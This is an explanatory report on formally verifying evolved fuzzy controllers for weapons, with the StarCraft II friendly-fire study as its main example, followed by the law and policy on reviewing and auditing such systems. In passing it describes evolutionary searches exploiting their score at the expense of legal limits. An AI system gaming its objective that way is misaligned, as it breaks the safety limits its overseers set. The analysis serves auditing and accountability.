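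A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver does the same for formulas with many inputs. It returns either values that satisfy the formula or "unsatisfiable". *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), a study of models that predict ground movement, notes that the solver always finishes for linear arithmetic. Fuzzy controllers with several inputs usually multiply them together, which makes the problem harder.

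Arnett, Cook and colleagues, in *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, applied the method to a controller that balances a pendulum upright. It has two inputs, the pendulum's error in angle and the rate at which that error is changing. Seven labels for each input, from "negative big" to "positive big", divide the possible inputs into 6 × 6 = 36 regions. Within each region the output is a single polynomial:

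K₁x₁ + K₂x₂ + K₁₂x₁x₂ + K₀

The specification required the controller to push in one direction when both inputs were positive and in the other when both were negative. It required nothing when the signs differed. Z3, a widely used solver, found no violation in any of the 36 regions.

The researchers then planted a bad rule, and Z3 found it. This test was useful because their printed formula checks whether *every* input violates the specification, when it should check whether *any* input does. A negative result from the printed formula would prove almost nothing. But a single bad rule changed the result, so the program they ran almost certainly checked for any violation. An auditor can test any verification tool the same way.

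They also tried to prove that the pendulum always settles. A simulation had found no problem at the points it tested, but Z3 found violations in two of the 36 regions. The controller may still be stable, because the proof relied on one trial function and a different one might have worked. A counterexample to a specification such as "never fire below 0.9", however, proves that the controller violates it.

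### ALPHA's developers' claim

Ernest and Cohen wrote that they could convert the fuzzy controllers inside ALPHA into logical models and check them against a set of properties "for all possible initial conditions at once". They cited a general handbook chapter on SMT solvers and a paper on the stability of a different fuzzy controller. The pendulum study makes the method credible for small fuzzy controllers, but Ernest and Cohen published no specification, proof or counterexample for ALPHA itself, and there is no public evidence that anyone else has proved anything about it.

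The phrase "initial conditions" is also easy to misread. The method covers every combination of inputs to the rules, but not every starting position of an air battle. Covering those would require a model of how the aircraft and missiles move.

ALPHA would be harder to verify than the pendulum controller. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) lists the features that make a fuzzy tree suitable for a solver: a finite set of rules, no randomness, no feedback loops, no memory of earlier inputs, and outputs that are polynomials within each region. ALPHA used the history of some inputs and adjusted some of its settings during a mission. An auditor could still treat each adjustable setting as an extra input and ask for a proof over its whole range, but the solver would have a larger formula to check.

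### Evolving and checking a StarCraft II controller

The most detailed public demonstration came from a team that included ALPHA's lead developer. In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023) evolved a genetic fuzzy tree for a battle in the computer game StarCraft II, then checked it against four specifications.

The controller's side had six marines, a siege tank and a medivac, an aircraft that heals the marines. They faced 16 zerglings, fast insect-like creatures that attack at close range. When the game's built-in software controlled both sides, the marines' side lost, with at least seven zerglings still alive on average. The tank matters most for an audit because its shots also damage friendly units near the target.

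The tree consisted of small fuzzy controllers with two inputs each. One calculated how urgently each marine needed healing, and two handled the marines' movement and fire. Three more controlled the tank's fire. They rated how effective a shot would be and how safe it would be for friendly units, then combined the two ratings into a bid from 0 to 1. The tank fired at the target with the highest bid, but only if that bid was above 0.5.

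The search ran 60 candidates for 50 generations. Each candidate played three times per generation, for a total of 9,000 engagements, and kept the worst of its three scores, so that one lucky game could not carry a weak candidate. The fitness function was:

F = 25·(marines alive) + friendly health − enemy health − (time steps)/100

The best candidate scored 389.49. It earned 100 points for four surviving marines and 292 for remaining health, and lost 2.51 for time. The formula penalises friendly fire only through the health and lives lost, so a shot that killed a marine could still raise the score if it also killed enough zerglings.

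Ernest, Arnett and Phillips then froze this candidate and checked it with jKind, a program that searches for violations of logical specifications. All the values below run from 0 to 1.

| Specification | Formula | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Healing: give low priority to a healthy marine who is not under attack | Health > 0.75 and damage rate = 0 ⇒ healing bid < 0.25 | Failed: bid of 0.3 at full health |
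| Shared targets: do not waste fire on a nearly dead enemy that another marine is already attacking | Target health < 0.15 and marines assigned > 0 ⇒ fire bid < 0.25 | Held |
| Weakened friends: do not hit them unless the shot would do very high damage to the enemy | Friendly damage > 0, lowest friendly health between 0.15 and 0.40, and effectiveness < 0.75 ⇒ fire bid < 0.50 | Failed: bid of 0.55 |
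| No friendly fire: never damage a friendly unit | Friendly damage > 0 ⇒ fire bid < 0.50 | Failed on the same input |

The controller met the shared-targets specification although the search did not require it, probably because the score already rewarded compliance indirectly. Marines who waste shots take longer to win and lose more health. The score did not similarly reward obeying the bans on hitting friendly units. Evolution may therefore produce compliance where a limit also helps the controller win, but an auditor cannot count on it where the limit makes winning harder.

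### Repairing the rules by hand

The healing failure was easy to trace because only one rule determined the output at full health with no incoming damage: if health is very high and damage is none, the healing bid is low. The researchers changed "low" to "very low" and built a small scene to show the difference. With the original rule, the medivac first healed the less wounded of two marines, and the other died. With the repaired rule, both survived.

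In the counterexample for the tank, a friendly unit with a health of 0.25 was within range of the blast. The shot had an effectiveness of 0.5 and a safety rating of 0.5, and the resulting bid was 0.55, just over the threshold. Changing any of the tank's three controllers could have fixed the failure. The researchers lowered the outputs of the safety controller because this kept the labels' meanings sensible. For the complete ban on friendly fire, they tuned the rules further by hand until jKind proved compliance. They report that the repaired controllers met the specifications for all inputs.

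The solver returned an exact input. Because the rules were readable, a person could see why the controller had responded to it as it did and choose a repair.

### The version that lost its mission

The researchers tested the repairs to the tank's controller in a scene with one tank, two marines and six zerglings. Under the complete ban on friendly fire, the tank took one safe shot and then stopped firing when the zerglings surrounded the first marine. The controller obeyed its specification throughout, but both marines died, and the tank could not fire at enemies so close to it.

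Ernest, Arnett and Phillips compare this with a speed limit, which slows a car down but is still necessary. The comparison is fair, and for a legal limit such as the ban on attacking civilians, losing a mission is not a reason to relax it. But the result does not show how much the ban has to reduce mission performance, because the rules had evolved without it and the researchers then imposed it on the tank alone. A search that included the ban from the start might have produced marines that stay away from the tank's targets. The result also comes from one small scene, and the paper gives no score for any repaired version on the original mission.

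### The marine whom the specification did not protect

In the same scene, the tank with the original controller fired on a group of zerglings around the first marine, who was nearly dead, and killed the marine too. It later killed the second marine, who was wounded but about to win. After the researchers repaired the controller to meet the weakened-friends specification, the tank spared the second marine but still killed the first.

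That death complied with the specification, which protects units only when their health is between 0.15 and 0.40. The first marine's health was below 0.15. In English, the specification covers a unit "between very low and low health", which a reader could easily take to include very low health, but the formula excludes it. The formula also excludes units with health above 0.40, perhaps because they would probably survive a hit.

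The designers may have left out the nearly dead on purpose, reasoning that they would die anyway. A reviewer who heard only that the tank had a proven rule for protecting weakened friends would probably assume that the rule included them. The solver could not reveal this misunderstanding, because it checks only the formula it is given.

An auditor can look for gaps like this one by asking the solver for any situation in which the tank fires while a friendly unit is within the blast. The solver would return an example, and the auditor could exclude that kind of case and ask again. Each kind of case then needs either a justification or a new specification. Somebody still has to judge the answers, but this is easier than thinking of every omission in advance.

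### What the proofs leave out

The proofs cover the controller's numerical output, which does not always match what the unit does. A tank bid below 0.5 means "hold fire", but siege tanks in StarCraft II cannot natively hold their fire, so for the test scenes the researchers placed a structure off-screen for the tank to shoot at instead. Whether the tank spared its own side also depended on the software that turned the bid into an action. In a real weapon, an auditor would have to check that software separately.

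The proofs also leave out the game's dynamics, meaning how units move, how much damage they do and how long they take to reload. A proof can therefore show that the controller never makes a certain bid for a certain input, but not that every marine will survive or that the controller will avoid situations where every option is bad, such as being surrounded. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips suggest adding parts of the dynamics to the model, which would be much harder but could allow proofs about losses.

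The proofs also do not establish that the inputs are correct. The game supplies each unit's side and health, but a real system has to estimate them, and a wrong label defeats a proven specification just as it defeats the hold-fire rule.

In an example from engine maintenance, Henry and colleagues built a fuzzy tree that estimates the damage to each part of a jet engine and then how many flights the engine has left. They designed it so that if the estimated damage reaches its maximum, the remaining life is zero. This property should be provable, although they ran no solver. But the sensors they used could not clearly distinguish wear in the fan. When only the fan was failing, the estimated damage rose only part of the way to its maximum, and the tree predicted too much remaining life. Its typical error in these cases was about 20 flights, compared with 10 to 13 for other faults. The property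 would still hold as the engine failed, because it only constrains the prediction when the estimated damage reaches its maximum.

### Size and independence

The StarCraft tree had 150 rules. A single controller with the same ten inputs and four outputs would have needed 4 × 5¹⁰ = 39,062,500 rules, too many for the researchers' computer to hold in memory. A reduced version with about 4.2 million rules ran but performed much worse than the tree after the same training. The number of regions a solver must consider also grows quickly with the number of inputs. In a controller like the pendulum's, five labels per input give 4 × 4 = 16 regions for two inputs, but over a million for ten.

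Splitting the controller into small parts therefore makes verification practical, but it can limit performance. The researchers also tried merging the tank's three controllers into one, which raised the number of rules from 75 to 625. The merged version finished training with a slightly higher score, though one run of each is too few to show that it was better. They kept the smaller design because it was easier to verify and explain.

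All three authors worked for Thales, the defence and electronics company that sells both the fuzzy-logic software and the genetic algorithm they used. They declared this and said they could not share the software or the finished controller. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the proofs and can check only whether the formulas, counterexamples and repairs are consistent with each other.

Thales' *AI toolkit for civil and military critical decisions* advertises "Verifiable, Ethical and Certifiable AI" for uses that include air defence and fighters. The StarCraft study supports "verifiable" for small controllers and chosen specifications. It does not support "ethical", because none of the four specifications limits harm to people outside the controller's own side, including civilians and those who surrender.

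### The drone corridor study

An earlier project by an overlapping team shows that verification can also end with failures still unrepaired. Arnett, Ernest and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation*, evolved a controller that flies a simulated drone through a corridor and collects targets. In this case a "target" is just a point to visit. Five distance sensors measure how close the corridor's walls are. Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), a feature that the team approved, describes the four specifications:

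- At its minimum or maximum speed, the drone never receives a command beyond its capabilities.
- If the distance ahead is less than the room the drone needs to turn, it does not turn.
- If a side sensor reads less than 50 metres, the drone turns away from that wall.
- If the drone is flying straight along the middle of a straight corridor, it keeps flying level.

The evolved controller violated several of these. According to Research Outreach, verification also established which behaviours it never violated, which simulation alone could not have done. The team left the repairs for later work. Henry and colleagues say this study "verified" the controller. The word can mean that someone ran the check or that the controller passed it, so an auditor who reads that a system is "verified" should ask for the result for each specification.

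Two of the specifications, as Research Outreach words them, can also contradict each other. If one wall is close ahead and another is close to one side, they require the drone both to turn away and not to turn. No controller could do both, so a solver would return a counterexample however good the controller was. The original formulas may rule this case out. An auditor can check by running the solver on the specifications alone, to look for a situation in which no action satisfies them all. For weapons, it is better to find such conflicts before the search begins, because the search would otherwise favor whichever violation has the smaller penalty.

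### How neural networks compare

Neural networks, at least those of modest size, can now be formally verified. Ernest's claim in Thales' *Introducing the Artificial Intelligence Toolkit that makes AI simple for critical decision-making* that fuzzy trees can be formally verified "whereas other methods cannot" is therefore no longer true. An annual competition compares tools that verify neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition ranked 13 tools.

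The best tools calculate upper and lower bounds on a network's output for a whole range of inputs. If the bounds are tight enough to prove the specification, the tool stops. Otherwise it splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates tighter bounds for each.

ACAS Xu is the closest case to a combat controller. Its 45 neural networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The first attempts to check their ten safety properties took from seconds to days per query, and some never finished. The 2026 verification competition allowed 116 seconds per query.

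Other tests in the competition come closer to the proofs that the StarCraft study left for future work. In one set of nine control tasks, the model includes the system's dynamics, and the tools must show that a safety condition holds everywhere in a bounded space of situations. But it takes only two to six numbers to describe each of those situations, while ALPHA had more than 150 inputs.

The tools can also handle much larger networks if the question is narrow enough. For one image classifier in the competition, which has 138 million parameters, they check whether small changes to the pixels of one image can change the label the classifier gives it. For a weapon, this kind of check could show that slight noise would not make the system relabel one photograph of a civilian lorry, but not that the system recognises civilian lorries in general, because nobody can write a formula that picks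 out every image of one.

Even narrow questions can take too long to answer. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, the leading tool did not resolve about 5 per cent of 60,000 queries, including 14 per cent of the queries for the hardest network.

Verification tools can also give wrong answers. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once while settling 3,164 queries, and another tool did so 94 times. Some difficulties come from rounding, because many tools calculate with exact numbers while the deployed program rounds them. An auditor can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as a bid below 0.49 instead of 0.50. The organisers eventually want tools that report no counterexample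 to produce a proof that a separate program can check, and an auditor of a fuzzy controller should want this too.

Small fuzzy trees still have an advantage over small neural networks, mainly because they are easier to repair. A solver can find a counterexample in either, but designers would usually have to retrain the network to fix it. A larger readable program, such as FAMOU's evolved code, may be harder to verify than a small network because its loops and calls to other software are difficult to turn into formulas.

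### Feeding counterexamples back into the search

Designers can return a controller's counterexamples to the genetic algorithm instead of repairing the controller by hand. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips describe this option but made repairs by hand in their study. The designers keep a list of every counterexample found so far, and a penalty term subtracts points for each one that a candidate still fails.

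In the StarCraft case, the first entry on the list would require the healing bid to be below 0.25 when health is 1 and the damage rate is 0. Checking this takes a single calculation and no simulated battle. Once the search has a good candidate that passes the whole list, the solver checks that candidate for all inputs. If the solver finds a counterexample, the designers add it to the list and continue the search. If it finds none, the candidate meets the specification.

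The solver is necessary because a candidate can pass every case on the list without meeting the specification. For example, it might lower the healing bid at a health of exactly 1 but leave it too high at 0.9. A solver also finds violations even if they would occur too rarely to appear in a sample of episodes, but it can only check specifications about the controller's own inputs and outputs.

The solver can also return inputs that could never occur, such as an enemy that is both destroyed and attacking. Designers may exclude such cases, but each exclusion is an assumption that an auditor has to check. For example, if they exclude a civilian aircraft inside the combat zone as impossible, the proof no longer covers the most important case.

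Running the solver on every candidate could be slow. The StarCraft search evaluated 3,000 candidates. If each check took 116 seconds, the time limit for ACAS Xu, checking them all would take about four days. Checking only the best candidate in each generation would take about 97 minutes. Small fuzzy trees may be quicker to check.

### What to prove again after a change

A proof applies to one version of the controller. When the search produces a new rule set, the designers have to repeat every proof, even if the new rules look almost the same. If they repair the rules by hand instead, some proofs can remain valid. In the StarCraft tree, the medivac and the tank have separate controllers, so changing the tank's rules cannot affect the healing specification. But the two specifications for the tank's fire depend on the same three controllers, so after changing a controller to satisfy one specification,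 the designers have to check both.

A controller proven to meet the complete ban on friendly fire needs no separate proof for the weakened-friends specification, because the ban covers every case in which that specification applies. The reverse is not true, and a controller loosened from the complete ban to the narrower limit needs a new proof.

Changes outside the rules can also affect what a proof guarantees. If engineers raise the tank's firing threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, the old proofs still guarantee that it holds fire, since a bid below 0.5 is also below 0.6. If they lower it to 0.4, a bid of 0.45 still satisfies the proven formula, but the tank fires. Replacing a sensor or changing how the software calculates "friendly damage" can leave the formula true while changing what it means. The designers then have to validate the inputs again, which a solver cannot do.

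The designers also have to repeat the simulated tests after a repair, as after any other edit to the rules, because a repair that passes every proof can still move a problem to behavior that no specification covers.

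## What do law and military policy require an audit to show?

Engineers have to repeat their proofs and tests whenever an evolved controller changes. Lawyers have a similar problem, because the main legal check on a new weapon happens before anyone uses it and covers the weapon as it was then.

### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies whenever a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether any international rule that binds it would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers consider the weapon's expected use, not every possible misuse. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature.

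For an evolved rule set, the hardest question is usually whether the weapon is indiscriminate, because the answer depends on what the rules do where forces will use them. A reviewer therefore needs both a violation rate and a description of the environment in which it was measured. Passing the review does not make any particular attack lawful, since the commander must still apply distinction and proportionality to each one.

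The state, not the manufacturer, must review a weapon, even one it buys abroad. That could be difficult with an evolved controller. The Thales team said it could not share the software or the finished controller from its StarCraft study, and a buyer whose contract did not require disclosure would have no more access than the study's readers.

Article 36 sets no procedure and does not oblige states to publish the results of their reviews. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, counts 174 states that have ratified the Protocol. Fewer than 20 states were known to review weapons systematically, according to estimates from the 2010s. Others may do so in secret, but outsiders can't check the quality of those reviews. The United States is not a party to the Protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy.

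It is also debatable whether new rules in an old drone make a new weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, a new rule set clearly needs a review. If only the drone counts, developers could replace all its rules and say the weapon was the same.

### When is a new review due?

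A genetic algorithm can produce a new rule set overnight, and armed forces will want one whenever an enemy changes tactics. Article 36 does not say how large a change must be before the state has to review the weapon again. The usual view is that a modification needs a review if it alters what the weapon does, but it is hard to tell whether a new set of evolved rules does that.

An audit needs to show where the old and new versions disagree, as well as how often they agree. With SAMUEL's 25 million combinations of sensor readings, two versions that agree on 99.9 per cent still differ on 25,000. Those differences matter more than the agreement elsewhere if they include the cases where a contact is near and unidentified.

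One alternative is for lawyers to review the process once. They would approve the fitness function, the specifications and the tests, and any rule set that passed the tests could then go into service. This is fast, but it would give rule sets that rarely violate a limit many chances to pass. Suppose developers evolve a new version every week, and each is as flawed as rule set C in the penalty example, which has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 3,000 episodes. The chance that at least one version passes within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 per cent.

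A reasonable compromise would require a full review when anyone changes the fitness function, a specification, the types of target or the intended environment, or when the new rules act differently from the old ones in any situation that a legal limit covers. Other changes would need only new tests and proofs. This compromise doesn't work for a controller that keeps evolving after activation, because the reviewer would have no fixed set of rules to examine.

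### US Directive 3000.09

The most detailed public policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

Its testing requirements are more specific. Weapons must work as expected against adversaries who adapt. They must keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and if they can't, they must stop or ask the operator. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", a term that fits the case where three sensible-looking rules together led to firing on an unidentified contact. The technology must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain it.

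The directive calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements but gives no maximum violation rate, and it leaves officials to set minimum standards of risk and reliability. It also says that reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so developers could not satisfy it with a rule set that never fires a weapon.

The directive requires many autonomous weapons to have approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from these approvals, including some that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. The directive doesn't apply to mines at all, so it wouldn't cover evolved rules for a mine like CAPTOR.

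An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its "system algorithms" change so substantially that the old approval no longer covers them. For a re-evolved controller, "algorithms" should be read to include the evolved rules, because those rules operate the weapon. The wording is loose enough that developers could argue the algorithm is unchanged if the same program searched for the rules with the same fitness function, but that reading would make the requirement almost useless.

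Under the directive, engineers must verify and test any change made after the first operational tests, however small, to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. They must also look for new "operating states", and the Pentagon's testing office can order extra tests for each one. Separately, the military services must carry out a legal review when they intend to modify such a weapon.

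The directive also requires tests to show that AI-based weapons can be reprogrammed rapidly. Rapid reprogramming helps developers correct a dangerous rule, and evolution can produce replacements quickly. But every replacement needs checking, which may take much longer than the evolutionary search.

In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. As worded, the waiver does not cover the separate sections that require testing and legal review, so an auditor should still ask for both when a weapon has received a waiver.

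### The 2026 order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

The White House order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. That standard is demanding for evolved rules, because SAMUEL's plans did badly when the missile's starting conditions varied more than they had in training.

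Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor could not send out a re-evolved rule set without that approval, though the government would still have to decide how much checking to do before granting it.

Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defense secretary in a letter a week after the order that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego also raised the possibility that an adversary would deliberately trigger such an incident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. According to Breaking Defense, Shanahan, a veteran of Pentagon policy debates, thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an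 Overhaul*, also favours an update, to settle what "autonomous weapons" means.

The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027. Its mission, as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), includes rapidly building unmanned capabilities "to operationalize adaptation". The quoted mission does not mention testing or legal review, though other documents may cover both. A command that exists to adapt quickly will want frequent software changes, so the question of when a new review is due will come up often.

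### What other governments say about software that changes itself

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the six principles for military AI that NATO adopted in 2021 mention evolutionary search or software that modifies itself. NATO's principles call for traceability, testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An auditor can apply these to evolved rules, but they are too general to determine whether a particular rule set passes.

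France and China have both addressed self-modification. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined partly by their ability to change their own operating rules beyond a set framework of use. China told the UN talks in 2018 that the weapons it wanted to discuss had five characteristics, including "evolution", which meant that the device learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

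Both descriptions concern change during use, so a rule set that developers evolved in a simulator and then froze would fit neither, even if nobody understood its rules. China's list also included that the weapon cannot be switched off, so a system that evolved in the field but had an off switch might not fit China's description either.

### The UN negotiations after November 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts' 2025 draft came closer to what an auditor needs. It would have states limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and maintain human judgement and control appropriate to the context. It would also in effect rule out weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and control as the law requires. Predictability is the hardest of these to check, because the draft doesn't specify how predictable a weapon's effects must be.

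These provisions are not binding on anyone. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the Group adopted a heavily weakened text in September, and that the November Review Conference then dropped its proposed treaty mandate in stages. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support at the start of the week. By two o'clock on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold's newsletter openly favours a treaty, but the outcome it describes matches other reports.

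Jurist names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Their opposition was enough to block a protocol because the convention requires consensus. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

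The experts' new mandate runs through 2028, so auditors will probably have no new treaty rules to apply before 2029. Until then they must rely on existing law and on national policies, which have different requirements and can change at short notice, as the American order shows.

### Can compliance have a score?

Since 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded attempts to measure whether autonomous systems are ready for ethically difficult missions, through a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). Under an ASIMOV contract, Arkin and colleagues propose "Autonomous Readiness Levels", which testers and commanders would use to decide whether to deploy a weapon. Arkin designed the ethical governor, and two of the four authors work for Lockheed Martin.

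The method begins with the claim that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can test that directly, so the researchers divide it into claims about the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They keep dividing these until they reach claims that observations can support. They store the result as a graph, which lets an auditor see which evidence each conclusion depends on.

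For each principle, the weapon receives a number and sometimes a letter. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the minimum a military lawyer would accept, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements over that minimum. Letters mark abilities beyond the legal minimum. An A, for example, marks the ability to deliberately reduce civilian harm further than the law requires, so a weapon might score 2A for "responsible".

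Three components determine the level:

- Ethical difficulty describes the mission and is scored in advance.
- Ethical capability describes the weapon, judged from documents such as its design and test records.
- Ethical activity describes what the weapon does in many simulated variations of the mission.

The example mission is the convoy scenario from the governor's demonstration. The paper proposes a measurement but gives no evidence that it works. It reports no scores for any weapon and does not give the formula that combines the components.

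It makes sense to test many variations of a mission and account for its difficulty, since a clean record on easy missions proves little. The scale is more doubtful, because it is unclear what a 20 per cent improvement in legality would mean. If it means 20 per cent fewer expected civilian deaths, the number depends on how the simulator models civilians. If it includes proportionality, someone still has to specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

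The design documents for evolved controllers describe the search more than the rules it found, so a high score for capability could reflect careful paperwork. Developers would also be tempted to put the readiness level into the fitness function. The level would then no longer be independent evidence, unless auditors calculated it with scenarios the search had never used.

### The records an auditor would need

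The Pentagon's "traceable" principle asks for auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, but neither it nor Article 36 lists the records to keep for an evolutionary search. The faults that such searches produce suggest this list:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Fitness function, with every change to its weights | What did the search reward, and how many wins could outweigh a violation? |
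| Simulator version and settings | Which situations could arise, and did they include civilians? |
| Random seeds | Can an outsider rerun the search and get the same rule set? |
| Rejected candidates and their scores | How many did the developers try, and did they pass over a safer one? |
| Abandoned searches | Did the developers keep searching until one result passed? |
| Specifications, with dates and reasons | Did anyone loosen a limit after seeing the results? |
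| Later edits | Are the rules in the weapon the ones that passed the tests? |

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its apparently random choices. With the same seed, software and settings, the search should return the same rules. If it doesn't, some record is probably wrong or missing, although differences in rounding or in the timing of parallel computers can also change the result. When a language model writes the mutations, developers also have to save every instruction and reply, because the supplier may change or withdraw the model.

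Developers are more likely to delete the records of rejected candidates than any others, though these may be the most informative. An investigator can't tell from the final rule set that a compliant alternative existed. If the files show that the developers had the fully compliant rule set A and chose the higher-scoring C, the investigator can ask them why. The auditor also needs the number of candidates to work out how far to correct the bound from a clean test record.

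The rule sets take up too little storage to justify deleting them. A search on SAMUEL's scale evaluates 20,000 rule sets of up to 32 rules each. At 100 bytes per rule, they take up at most 64 megabytes.

Recording dated reasons for a specification helps when it contains something unexpected. The StarCraft rule to protect weakened friends left out those who were nearly dead. The formula alone can't show whether the designers intended this, but an explanation written at the time could.

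### Who is responsible for a rule nobody wrote?

Suppose a weapon with evolved rules destroys a civilian truck. Investigators find the rule that triggered the strike, but no person wrote it, and it had never caused a violation in testing. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, call the normative framework for such weapons "contested and incomplete", and responsibility is among its most contested parts.

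In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for harm caused by machines that learn. His examples included programs that evolve. Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and that the makers of such machines can do neither. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. But it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander if neither could predict what the weapon would do, and punishing a machine is meaningless. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

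This argument is strongest in criminal law. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts accept recklessness. The commander in the truck case relied on a weapon that had passed its review. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but a rule set is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. The developers ran 3,000 tests without a failure, and the lawyers examined the material they were given. If all of them took reasonable care, a court may have nobody to convict, even though the same attack would be a crime if a soldier carried it out knowing the truck was civilian.

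Critics reply that people made the decisions that produced the rule, even though nobody wrote it. Somebody set the penalty weight, left certain civilians out of the simulator, or accepted a test too short to find rare violations. Somebody also decided to field rules that no one fully understood. A soldier who lays a landmine doesn't choose its victim, but few people would say nobody is responsible for the mine. Foreseeing the kind of harm is enough to make someone responsible, and by now any competent developer should foresee that an evolutionary search may exploit its score.

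The state is also responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Under the presidential order of June 2026, commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible and accountable for meeting its obligations. If the ICRC is right that a weapon is unlawful when its user can't understand or predict its output, then fielding such a weapon is already a violation, and investigators don't have to identify who wrote its decision rule.

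Honest mistakes by soldiers can also kill civilians without anyone being guilty of a crime, and most lawyers do not see this as a reason to ban soldiers. Those who think the responsibility gap is a real problem can answer that a soldier's mistake usually ends with one attack, while a bad rule is in every copy of the weapon. A soldier can also explain what happened, apologise and learn from it. Compensation between states may never reach the victim's family.

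The critics have the better argument about responsibility in general, because the state remains responsible and people make the decisions behind a search. There is a gap in criminal liability, but only where everyone involved took proper care. How often the gap appears in practice will depend partly on the records. A file showing that developers lowered a penalty after seeing violations is evidence of recklessness. If they deleted it, they may look as innocent as a careful team, so a state that does not require these records makes the gap wider than necessary.
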